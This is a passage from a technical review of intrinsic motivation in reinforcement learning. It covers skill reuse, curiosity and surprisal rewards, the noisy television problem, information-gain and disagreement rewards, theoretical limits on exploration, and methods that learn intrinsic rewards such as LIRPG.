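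An agent can reuse a skill by training it further. Eysenbach and colleagues took the DIAYN skill that scored highest on a task and continued training it with the task reward. The half cheetah, the ant and a one-legged hopper all learned faster this way than from scratch. However, the comparison didn't count the steps used to learn the skills. The researchers justified this by assuming either that only the task reward is hard to obtain, or that the skills will be reused for many tasks. Training from scratch could still be better for a single task where experience is hard to collect.

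The other approach keeps the skills fixed and trains a controller to choose among them. In one test, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order and received a reward only when it reached one. The controller picked a new skill every 100 steps, so it made far fewer decisions than an agent that chooses every movement. In another test, the half cheetah had to jump over hurdles, and its controller picked a skill every 10 steps. DIAYN did better on both tasks than two standard learning algorithms and an exploration bonus.

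The available skills limit what such a controller can do. Eysenbach and colleagues tried to imitate four demonstrations by choosing the closest DIAYN skill for each, which worked for standing upright, flipping and falling face-first, but not for a handstand. A wider range of skills should help. Park and colleagues trained controllers on skills from several methods, and METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on five tasks. Those tests compared the methods with one another, so they help show which skills to learn, but not whether learning them first saves time overall.

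*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) extends reusable skills to richer worlds. It divides recordings of behaviour into skills and uses a grammar to combine them into larger ones. The method needs no rewards or action labels, and works from images in the full version of *Minecraft* and in Craftax, a simpler survival game. In a proof of concept, the resulting hierarchies made learning on later tasks faster and more stable. The skills came from existing recordings, not from an agent pursuing an intrinsic reward, so the result supports the part of the approach that also held up in Barto and Şimşek's playroom, which is that reusable skills help whatever reward produced the behaviour.

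## Rewards for surprise, learning progress and information

With the simplest knowledge rewards, an agent earns more when its model of the environment makes a worse prediction. If the model gave the state that followed a probability of $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the reward is

$$r_t = -\log_2 p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

which researchers call surprisal. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 earns 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 earns 3 bits, and one that the model was certain of earns nothing. An agent with this reward goes where its model is poor. The data it collects there improve the model, the reward falls, and the agent moves on. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trace the idea back to one of Schmidhuber's papers from 1991.

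When the outcome is a list of numbers, such as an image, researchers usually use the squared error of the prediction as the reward. This amounts to surprisal for a model that always predicts a normal distribution of the same width.

### Choosing what to predict

Predicting every pixel of the next image is hard, and many of the pixels don't matter. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps watching the leaves, although they have no effect on it. Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to predict only what it can control and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

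Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) approximates this with three networks that train together:

1. An encoder turns each observation $s_t$ into a list of features $\phi(s_t)$.
2. An inverse model receives the features from before and after a step, and guesses which action the agent took.
3. A forward model receives the features from before the step and the action, and predicts the features after it.

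The reward is the forward model's error,

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat{\phi}$ is the prediction and $\eta$ sets the scale. These are the same kind of features that Never Give Up and E3B use, and they leave out the leaves, whose positions don't help the inverse model guess the action. The inverse model also prevents the encoder from giving every observation the same features, which would make prediction trivial and the reward zero everywhere. However, the other driver's car may not help identify the agent's action either, so the encoder may leave out something that matters.

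Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze from the video game *Doom*, where the agent earned a task reward only for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the base algorithm never found it, but with ICM added, it learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, ICM reached a perfect score in two of three runs, and a version that predicted pixels failed in all three. The researchers then repeated the 270-step test with 40% of the image replaced by white noise. ICM still reached a perfect score, but the pixel version, which had solved the same maze without the noise, struggled.

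They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying would have kept it in scenery it could already predict. It got no further because of a pit that takes 15 to 20 correct key presses to cross. When this agent continued training on the third level, the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 98. It couldn't get past a certain point and could already predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated.

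### Curiosity without a task reward

Several of the researchers who developed random network distillation also worked with Pathak on a much larger test. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They also removed the end-of-episode signal because it can give away the task. In some games, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is 1 for each step it stays alive. Without the signal, dying only returns the agent to the start of the game, which earns little reward because the agent has seen it many times and can predict it.

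The researchers measured success by the game score, which the agents never received. Agents that used an inverse model's features scored higher than random players in 75% of the Atari games. Agents that used features from an untrained encoder with random weights did so in 70%. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The inverse model's features beat the random features in only 55% of the games, but they carried over better to a new *Mario* level with different colours.

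In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on, so a curious agent keeps hitting them, which scores points. A curious agent that controlled both paddles in *Pong* learned to rally for so long that the game software broke down. An agent playing 2,048 copies of *Mario* in parallel discovered 11 levels.

Doing better than random play is a modest standard, and the results may also depend heavily on how people design games. Burda and colleagues point out that designers arrange games so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. A curious agent did worse than a random one in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, which can happen when score and novelty have little to do with each other or the agent explores inefficiently.

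The benefit was clearer when the researchers added a task reward for reaching the last room of a nine-room maze. Agents that received only the task reward never found the room, while agents that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

### Noise that never becomes predictable

Suppose an agent is rewarded for surprise and can watch someone toss a fair coin. Its model soon learns that heads has a probability of 1/2, and no model can predict the tosses better. Each toss still earns 1 bit. Five steps away is a sealed envelope that contains a number from 1 to 8. Opening it earns 3 bits, but only once. If the agent walks over, opens the envelope and walks back, it misses 11 tosses worth 11 bits, so it earns more by staying with the coin.

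Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after a television that shows random static. The envelope is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be removed by learning. The coin is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much the agent learns.

Elmoznino and colleagues proved that expected surprisal is the sum of the two. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works, and $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen and done before it observes $s_t$. For an ideal predictor,

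$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(s_t \mid h_t)\right] = I(s_t; \theta \mid h_t) + H(s_t \mid h_t, \theta).$$

The first term on the right is the information that the observation gives about the environment. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew $\theta$. For the envelope, the terms are 3 and 0 bits, and for the fair coin they are 0 and 1.

Most observations contain both information and noise. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The agent should expect heads with a probability of 0.75, so the first toss has an expected surprisal of 0.81 bits. If the agent knew which coin it was, the expected surprisal would average 0.5 bits, because the fair coin gives 1 bit and the two-headed coin gives 0. On average, the first toss therefore gives 0.31 bits of information about the coin and 0.5 bits of noise.

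Burda and colleagues tested the problem by adding a television to their maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random features and inverse-model features, although the agents sometimes eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The inverse model had helped with Pathak's white noise because the agent couldn't influence the noise. An inverse model can't filter out a television that the agent controls, because a new picture is good evidence that the agent changed the channel.

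The researchers had not noticed this effect in the ordinary games, but it can occur without true randomness. A model that is too simple, or an agent that sees only part of the state, can produce the same persistent errors, as in Sorg's Dark Room.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's reward for improving predictions, also from 1991, avoids paying for noise. Researchers call it learning progress. After each observation, the agent updates its model and compares how well the new and old versions predict what it has just seen:

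$$r_t = \log_2 p_{\text{new}}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) - \log_2 p_{\text{old}}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

A toss of the fair coin now gives no reward, because the probability of heads is 1/2 both before and after the toss. The envelope still gives a reward of 3 bits, because the probability of its number rises from 1/8 to 1.

The agent earns 0.36 bits on average for the first toss of the coin that may have two heads, a little more than the 0.31 bits of information the toss provides. The reward is larger because the agent tests its updated model on the same toss it used to update the model. The difference disappears as the agent becomes sure which coin it has.

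The main drawback is that the reward takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to update its model after every observation and then evaluate it twice. When Pathak and colleagues introduced ICM in 2017, they wrote that no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress was known, and they filtered the features instead. Later methods compare versions of the model from several steps apart (Latyshev and Panov, 2023, *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*).

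Rewarding learning progress can also fail when a pattern takes a lot of data to learn. Until its error starts to fall, the agent gets no more reward from the pattern than from noise, so it may leave before it has seen enough data.

### Rewarding information about the environment

An agent can also be uncertain in an explicit way, by keeping a probability for each possible version of the environment. Its reward is then how far an observation shifts those probabilities:

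$$r_t = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid h_t, s_t) \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid h_t, s_t)}{p(\theta \mid h_t)}.$$

On average, this equals the information term in Elmoznino and colleagues' formula, so noise earns nothing.

In 2016, Rein Houthooft and colleagues made this practical for neural networks with VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration). The agent's model is a network in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. After each step, the agent updates these distributions and earns a larger reward the more they change.

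Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) proved in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a reward for information gain fades to zero as the agent collects data. The value of each state then approaches its value under the task reward alone, so the information gain reward eventually stops interfering with the task. A reward for prediction error is not guaranteed to fade in a noisy environment. The proof assumes that the next state is a function of the current state and action plus normally distributed noise, and that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the true function.

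The reward may take a long time to fade. For one kind of model, Caron and colleagues found that it shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the model's input and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the environment's behaviour is. With $\alpha = 1$ and two dimensions, the agent needs 16 times as much data to halve the reward. With ten dimensions, it needs 4,096 times as much. This rate is for data collected passively, and an agent that chooses its observations may sometimes do better.

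VIME has other drawbacks. Updating a distribution for every weight takes a lot of computation in a large network. The agent learns the reward for an action only after taking it and seeing the result, which makes it hard to plan ahead. It also receives the same reward for information that is useless for its task as for information it needs.

In the *Doom* maze, VIME averaged 46% success, compared with 26% for its base algorithm alone and 100% for ICM. The comparison is imperfect because ICM used a different base algorithm and the VIME figures came from another group. The maze also had no television, so VIME's resistance to noise gave it no advantage.

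### Rewarding disagreement

An agent that trains several models on the same experience can use the disagreement between their predictions to estimate how much it would learn from an action before taking it. The models start with different random weights, so their predictions differ where data are scarce. As data accumulate, the predictions converge, even if the outcome is random.

Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, rewards the variance of the models' predictions. Caron and colleagues use a version that connects directly to information gain. With $M$ models,

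$$r(s,a) = H\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(s' \mid s,a)\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\left[p_m(s' \mid s,a)\right].$$

This is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions. If two models both give heads a probability of 0.5, the reward is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. If one gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each prediction has an uncertainty of only 0.47 bits, so the reward is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If half of the models give heads a probability of 0.5, as for a fair coin, and the other half give it a probability of 1, as for a two-headed coin, the reward is the 0.31 bits calculated earlier.

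Caron and colleagues compared this reward with others in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added noise to the car's movement, either equally everywhere or more at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. As the models trained, their disagreement fell to zero, while prediction error and the uncertainty of the averaged prediction levelled off above zero.

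The agents could use their models to simulate 100 steps ahead. With the disagreement reward, they got out of the valley within 1,000 steps in 17 of 20 runs with equal noise and 18 of 20 with uneven noise. With a reward for the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, they succeeded in 10 and 8 runs, respectively. With equal noise, an agent that received the disagreement reward but didn't plan never got out within 1,000 steps.

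The disagreement reward and planning worked best together. In a set of mazes, planning for the task reward alone brought little improvement, while planning with the disagreement reward usually reached the goal in far fewer steps than the alternatives. In two mazes where the agent was a simulated four-legged robot, only this combination succeeded.

Measuring disagreement between models takes less computation than maintaining exact probabilities, but the agent still has to train several models and, if it plans, simulate many possible futures. Caron and colleagues recommend rewarding disagreement when real experience is hard to collect, and simpler rewards otherwise. The models may also agree on a wrong prediction, in which case the agent gets no reward for investigating it. In a chain of 50 states, though, an ensemble of neural networks did almost as well as Gaussian processes, a method that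 calculates its uncertainty exactly but becomes very slow with large amounts of data.

### Measuring progress without retraining

Large sequence models offer another way to measure learning progress with less computation. After training on many different environments, such a model gets better at predicting a new one as it receives more observations from it, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. An agent can measure how much an observation helped by removing it from the model's input and checking how much worse the predictions become.

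Elmoznino and colleagues built a reward on this idea. For each observation $s_t$, it adds up the effect on every later prediction in the episode:

$$r_t = \sum_{t' = t+1}^{T} \left[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t' \setminus t})\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the sequence model and $h_{t' \setminus t}$ is the history with $s_t$ hidden.

They proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can match information gain in every environment. Their own reward fails when each state depends on the one before it. Suppose an agent takes random steps along a line and already knows the environment's rules. Its next position is much harder to predict if its current position is hidden, so seeing the current position earns a reward even though it reveals nothing new about the rules.

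The problem disappears when each result depends only on the action and the unknown facts, not on the previous result. The average reward is then never more than the information gain, and gets closer to it in longer episodes. For the coin that may have two heads, the average reward for the first toss is 0.07 bits if only one more toss follows, and approaches the information gain of 0.31 bits as the number of tosses grows. Schmidhuber's learning progress overestimates the gain, giving 0.36 bits for the same toss. In these experiments, the agent can also compute learning progress with a sequence model, by having the model predict a repeat of the same experiment.

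The researchers tested the rewards in three such settings. In one, the agent had to learn an unknown function by measuring it at points on a checkerboard, where some squares gave much noisier measurements than others. An agent rewarded for surprisal learned to measure the noisy squares. Its reward rose during training while its knowledge of the function got worse, and it ended up knowing less than an agent that chose points at random. Agents trained on either of the two rewards for improvement did as well as one trained directly on knowledge of the function.

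The other tests used *Mastermind*, a code-breaking game, and *Alchemy*, in which the agent discovers how potions transform stones. Surprisal worked well in both games without noise. When the researchers made one colour or stone produce random results, surprisal again did worse than random choice, while the new reward still worked. This matches the theory, since surprisal and information gain differ only when there is noise.

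These conditions favour in-context learning, because the sequence model had already trained on many environments of the same kind. That training used random actions, so the model's predictions may become less reliable when a curious agent chooses more unusual actions. The reward is also available only at the end of the episode, so it doesn't yet suit an agent that learns continuously over one long life.

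### An alarm that may never ring

Even a reward that an agent can calculate with little computation and maximize perfectly may not make it explore well. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) studied this mathematically in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* Their results describe the best policies under each reward, not how training proceeds. During training, an agent might gather useful evidence before it settles on a bad policy, or might never find a good one.

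Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. On its first step, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes:

- Inspect: the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays off.
- Play: the machine gives no report, but its display stays on. On every other step, the display shows a digit that the agent controls with its buttons, and a colour that is as random as a coin toss.

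The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. It knows how the display works from the start, so it can learn only about the alarm.

#### Why inspecting is better exploration

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record from one can substitute for the record from the other. This requires a procedure that turns the first record into a convincing version of the second. The procedure may use random numbers, but it must work in every possible world without information about which one is real. The agent may collect data for as long as it needs.

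An agent that inspects can produce a record of play. It copies its observations of the alarm, and makes up the display's colours by tossing a coin. An agent that plays can't produce the missing report. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or might never ring, and the agent's record is the same in both cases. Any procedure for filling in the report must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of them. More generally, if the agent inspects with probability $s$, the smallest possible error in the worst case is

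$$\frac{1-s}{2}.$$

#### Why three kinds of reward favour play

Viteri and colleagues use a pseudo-count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has seen the current reading, one of four possible. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, so its bonus shrinks quickly. The display provides more varied readings. Over 10,000 steps, they bound the total bonus at no more than 202 for inspecting and no less than 278 for playing. For any fixed period of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy chooses play.

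**Prediction error.** The agent earns 2 bits of surprisal on the first step in either mode, because it sees one of four equally likely readings. In inspect mode, one of these bits answers the question about the alarm, but it earns no more reward than a random colour. After that, the agent earns 1 bit on every second step in play mode and nothing in inspect mode. With a discount factor of 0.99, these later rewards add up to about 50 bits. Play mode is optimal for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

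**Empowerment.** In play mode, the agent can choose the digit, which gives it 1 bit of control whenever it observes the display. In inspect mode, it has no control over anything it sees. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore always plays. This result is less surprising than the others because Salge and colleagues had already said that empowerment is not designed to make agents explore.

In a separate small example, the best sets of skills under DIAYN also missed available information at least half of the time.

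Making the choice permanent maximizes the conflict, because an agent that could inspect the machine and then switch the display back on could get both the answer and the reward. The example shows that these rewards give no special weight to information, but it doesn't show how often agents miss information in ordinary environments.

#### When rewards for information fail

Rewards for information gain favour inspecting over playing if the agent discounts future rewards or has a fixed deadline. If it adds up its rewards with no discounting and no deadline, inspecting and playing earn the same total.

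Viteri and colleagues give the alarm a probability of 1/2 of never ringing, 1/4 of ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on, so the agent's initial uncertainty is 2 bits. Inspecting removes part of this uncertainty immediately, but an agent that plays instead removes almost all of it by waiting. After ten silent opportunities, the probability that the alarm will still ring is only 1 in 1,025. Both agents' total information gain approaches 2 bits, so the reward no longer gives a reason to inspect.

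On average, the agent that plays ends up knowing almost everything. It fails Viteri and colleagues' test because they require accuracy in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings after an extremely long time. A designer who trusts the initial probabilities might not consider this failure serious.

Another example shows a failure that doesn't depend on such unlikely cases. Four fair coins are hidden, so there are 16 equally likely possibilities. The agent can either see all four at once, or see three of them one at a time and never see the fourth. Viteri and colleagues compared four rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs: information gain; the Brier reward, which sums the squared changes in the probabilities; the Absolute reward, which sums the sizes of the changes; and the Hellinger reward, which sums the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

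| Reward | Total for all four coins at once | Total for three coins, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two rewards favour seeing less. Under the Absolute reward, seeing one coin at a time earns 1 per coin, because half of the remaining possibilities disappear and the others double in probability. Seeing all four coins together can't earn 4, because the total change in a set of probabilities is never more than 2. The agent therefore earns more by updating its beliefs in several small steps, even if it ends up knowing less. This preference holds for any discount factor of 0.9 or more.

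Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because their expected totals depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and the end. The agent therefore earns no extra reward by splitting the same evidence into smaller pieces.

#### When they succeed

Viteri and colleagues proved a result about agents that don't discount their rewards and that give a probability above zero to each of finitely many possible worlds. If the expected total reward is the change in some continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs, as it is for information gain and the Brier reward, then a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher expected total reward. If, in addition, some policy can reproduce the evidence from every other policy, the optimal policies are exactly those that can do this.

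Because the number of worlds is finite, the average error limits the error in the worst case. If the least likely world has probability $a$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error in any world is at most $\varepsilon / a$. With 16 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in each. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, whose probabilities approach zero, so the average error can be tiny even when the error for some delays is large. The researchers extended the result to certain infinite sets of worlds, but these don't include the alarm environment.

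They also examined compression progress, a form of learning progress that rewards the agent for finding a shorter description of everything it has seen. In their example, one button reveals an unknown bit and the other produces a random one. Both produce equally compressible records, so for any compressor without information about which button is which, at least one of the two arrangements has an optimal policy under which the agent never learns the bit. The case where the compressor has this information is still open.

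#### A reward built from the definition

Viteri and colleagues also defined a score that always increases when exploration improves, even with infinitely many worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of errors, one for each experiment on a list of those the agent could have carried out. Each error measures how badly the agent's record reproduces that experiment.

This score is hard to use because no algorithm can calculate it for every policy and environment. Even with this score, complete exploration is impossible in some environments. For example, if an agent can read only one of two hidden bits, no policy can learn both, and the weights determine which bit matters more.

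The researchers tried simplified versions in 22 small sets of worlds, where a computer could find the best three-step policies exactly. They measured how well each policy's record reproduced the hardest possible four-step experiment. A version that minimized the average error beat the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins over the Brier reward, and the researchers designed the later comparisons after looking at these cases. They therefore don't claim that the new score is better in general.

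## Learning the intrinsic reward from experience

People designed all the rewards for novelty, control and knowledge described so far. A computer can instead search for a reward function that solves the optimal reward problem. In the Boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on a list. This works only with a few features, because each new feature multiplies the number of candidates. If each feature has a weight with ten possible values, two features give 100 candidates and ten give 10 billion.

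### Evolving reward programs

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) uses genetic programming to evolve small programs that take some of the state variables as input and output a reward. The search scores each program by how well agents perform when they learn from its rewards, then makes new programs from the better ones.

Niekum tested this in the grid with food in one corner and water in another. When the programs received the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved reward did better than the best one from exhaustive search, because evolution could use any number, not only those on a list. Adding the agent's position as an input greatly enlarged the space of possible programs, but the result was slightly better still. Adding two or four random numbers as distractions slowed the search only a little.

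In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) identified three situations where searching for a reward function should be most useful: when the agent may face any of several environments, when its environment changes, and when its life is short. The gain was slight in an unchanging environment and larger when the environment changed or lifetimes were short. This fits the bounded-agent account, because agents with changing environments or short lives have less opportunity to learn from the task reward alone.

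Genetic programming can handle more variables than exhaustive search, but it still takes a lot of computation when agents are slow to train. Sorg objects that the method needs a separate lifetime to evaluate each candidate reward, and that it ignores what the designer knows about how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) note that random changes to a program often produce code that doesn't run. Their system, *Habitats*, has a language model write the changes instead.

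### Gradient ascent for planning agents

Sorg, Lewis and Singh's gradient method, PGRD (policy gradient for reward design), uses knowledge of how the agent calculates its behaviour from its reward. A planning agent does this by a fixed procedure, so the weights in its reward function are indirectly the weights of its policy. The designer can therefore work out how a small change in the reward would change what the agent does.

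An agent that looks $H$ steps ahead gives action $a$ after observation $o$ the value

$$Q^H(o,a) = R(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a) \max_b Q^{H-1}(o',b),$$

where $R$ is its reward and $T$ is its model of what happens next. It chooses actions with higher values more often. If $\beta$ stands for the reward's weights, the gradient of this value is

$$\nabla_\beta Q^H(o,a) = \nabla_\beta R(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \nabla_\beta Q^{H-1}(o',b^*),$$

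where $b^*$ is the best next action. This has the same form as the planning equation, so the agent can calculate both as it plans. Suppose its plan leads to a certain square two steps after the current one. With $\gamma = 0.95$, raising the reward for that square by 0.1 raises the value of the current action by about 0.09. PGRD combines this gradient with an estimate, from experience, of how the agent's choices affect the task reward. It then adjusts the weights accordingly.

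Sorg tested PGRD in the corridor grid with a visible worm, in a version where an agent that plans seven steps ahead needs no help. One set of agents had a separate reward weight for each combination of observation and action, 324 in all, which is far too many for exhaustive search. Within 5,000 steps, these agents were approaching the best possible score at every planning depth he reported. Agents with a few weights on features such as inverse recency learned faster than these if they planned at least four steps ahead, but those that planned less never reached the best score.

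He also gave agents a model that wrongly left out the walls between the corridors. With 324 weights, PGRD found rewards that made up for this error completely, but it took more than ten times as long. Agents that didn't use the model learned fastest.

PGRD's main restriction is that the agent must plan with a model of its environment. A full planning tree also grows exponentially with depth. Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues extended the approach to Atari games in 2016, but their planner used the game emulator as its model.

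### Gradients through a learning agent

The calculation is harder for an agent that learns from experience, because every past reward may have affected its current policy. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) worked backward through such an agent's whole lifetime and added up each reward's effect on its final fitness.

In the Boxes environment, the method improved a random reward function over 30 lifetimes. In tests, agents that learned from the improved reward obtained a total fitness of 13,833, compared with 13,374 for the best reward from exhaustive search. The 13,833 total combines environments where the new reward worked very well with others where it left the agent unable to learn. In the food-and-water grid, the method needed more than 100 lifetimes but still took minutes rather than hours.

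Dabney and Barto encountered problems that affect later methods too. Over a long lifetime, the gradient tended to grow out of control or shrink to almost nothing. The method could also get stuck at a reward that no small change would improve. A lifetime in which the agent never ate gave no gradient, so they changed the reward at random until a change worked.

### Updating the policy and the reward together

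In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) avoided the long calculation by looking only one policy update ahead. Their method, LIRPG, works with policy-gradient agents, which adjust the weights of a neural network to make actions followed by a high return more likely.

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the policy and $\eta$ the weights of a second network, which outputs an intrinsic reward $r^{\text{in}}_\eta$ for each state and action. After collecting an episode, the agent updates its policy on both rewards:

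$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t}\left(r^{\text{task}}_i + \lambda\, r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the update and $\lambda$ is the weight of the intrinsic reward. The method then asks how a different intrinsic reward would have changed this update, and whether the task return would have been higher as a result. If $J^{\text{task}}$ is the expected task return, the chain rule gives

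$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{task}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{task}} \; \nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

The first factor is how the task return depends on the new policy. The second is how the new policy depends on the reward network:

$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_t \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The task reward does not appear in this expression because it does not depend on $\eta$. LIRPG takes a small step in the direction of the product, which is the meta-gradient, and then repeats with a new episode. To use less experience, it estimates the first factor from the same episode and corrects for the fact that the old policy collected it.

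For example, suppose an agent chooses once between left and right. Going right earns a task reward of 1, and going left earns 0. The policy has one weight, currently 0, which makes both choices equally likely. The intrinsic reward for going right is an adjustable number $\eta$, also currently 0. Let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$. If the agent goes right, the update raises the policy weight to 0.05. Each extra unit of $\eta$ would have raised the weight by another 0.05, and the task return increases with the weight at an estimated rate of 0.49. The meta-gradient is $0.05 \times 0.49 \approx 0.024$, so the intrinsic reward for going right increases.

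If the agent goes left instead, the task return is zero and so is the meta-gradient. The same is true of any episode without task reward, at least in this basic form of the method. LIRPG therefore can't help an agent that has never found a task reward, such as one at the start of the combination lock.

#### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, with 50 million steps of training per run. Adding the learned reward to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, improved the score on all 15 games, by more than ten percent on nine of them. On every game except *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, LIRPG also beat a version of A2C that received a small constant reward for each step the agent stayed alive.

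These comparisons favour LIRPG somewhat. The researchers tried up to 24 combinations of settings for LIRPG on each game and reported the best, but they kept A2C at its default settings and tuned the constant reward on only two games. They also chose games where A2C was known to score well but learn slowly, so the results don't show whether LIRPG helps in games like *Montezuma's Revenge*.

In the robot experiments, five simulated bodies had to learn to move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and received their accumulated task reward only every 20 steps. LIRPG improved on PPO, another standard policy-gradient algorithm, for four of the five bodies but did worse on the four-legged ant. It also beat a constant reward for staying alive on four bodies and matched it on the half cheetah, even though the researchers had tuned that reward for each body and used the same LIRPG settings throughout.

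The researchers then trained policies on the learned reward alone. For three bodies, these policies did about as well as those trained on both rewards. They did worse for the one-legged hopper and better for the half cheetah. The network had evidently learned much of what the task required, since a reward for staying alive would not train a robot to move forward.

### A reward that covers a whole lifetime

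LIRPG improves a reward function while a single agent learns a single task. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a reward function over many lifetimes. Each lifetime has many episodes and starts with a new task and a random policy, so only the reward function carries over. The policy learns from this reward alone.

The reward function is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. It receives everything that has happened in the agent's lifetime, including the task rewards, and outputs an intrinsic reward at each step. It can therefore act like a visit count, or change its rewards once the agent has found something good. Training adjusts the network to maximise the lifetime return, the total discounted task reward from all the episodes. An intrinsic reward that leads to a bad episode can therefore still raise the lifetime return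 if the agent learns something that helps it in later episodes.

#### The truncated gradient and the lifetime value function

The full meta-gradient would have to pass through every policy update in a lifetime, and there can be thousands. Zheng and colleagues truncate the gradient after five updates. In their Empty Rooms environment, the agent updates its policy every eight steps, so the gradient covers only 40 steps of a lifetime that may last 20,000.

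A second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$, estimates the task reward still to come in the rest of the lifetime. The researchers replace the lifetime return with

$$G^{\text{life}}_t \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r^{\text{task}}_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n}),$$

where $\tau_{t+n}$ is the agent's history up to that point. For example, suppose an agent tries an unfamiliar object and loses 0.8 points. Its history now contains the object's value, which will help it choose in later episodes, and $V_\phi$ can include that benefit. The short gradient still shows how a different reward would have made the agent more or less likely to try the object. The result therefore depends heavily on how good the estimate is.

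#### What the reward networks learned

In Empty Rooms, the agent has to find an invisible goal somewhere in four rooms. The goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and then moves. New agents learned faster from the trained reward than from the task reward, even when a count-based bonus was added to the task reward. The trained reward encouraged them to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to keep returning to it. A count-based bonus and Pathak's curiosity reward also made agents explore, but kept distracting them after they found the goal.

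The trained reward had an advantage here because, unlike the other rewards, it contained knowledge from many earlier lifetimes. The experiment doesn't show that it would beat them in an unfamiliar world. But the network learned to reward novelty without being programmed to, and only for as long as novelty was useful.

Another environment has three objects, A, B and C, and the agent can reach one per episode. At any time, one of A and C is worth 1 and the other −1, and they swap values every 250 episodes. B is always worth −0.5. Agents using the learned reward recovered quickly after a swap. A few episodes before the swap, the reward began to penalise them for going to the object that was still best, which made their choices more random and easier to change.

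The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which were necessary. Without access to the lifetime history, the reward network did much worse. Training it on the return from single episodes instead of the lifetime return also hurt performance in three of the four environments.

### Storing what to strive for

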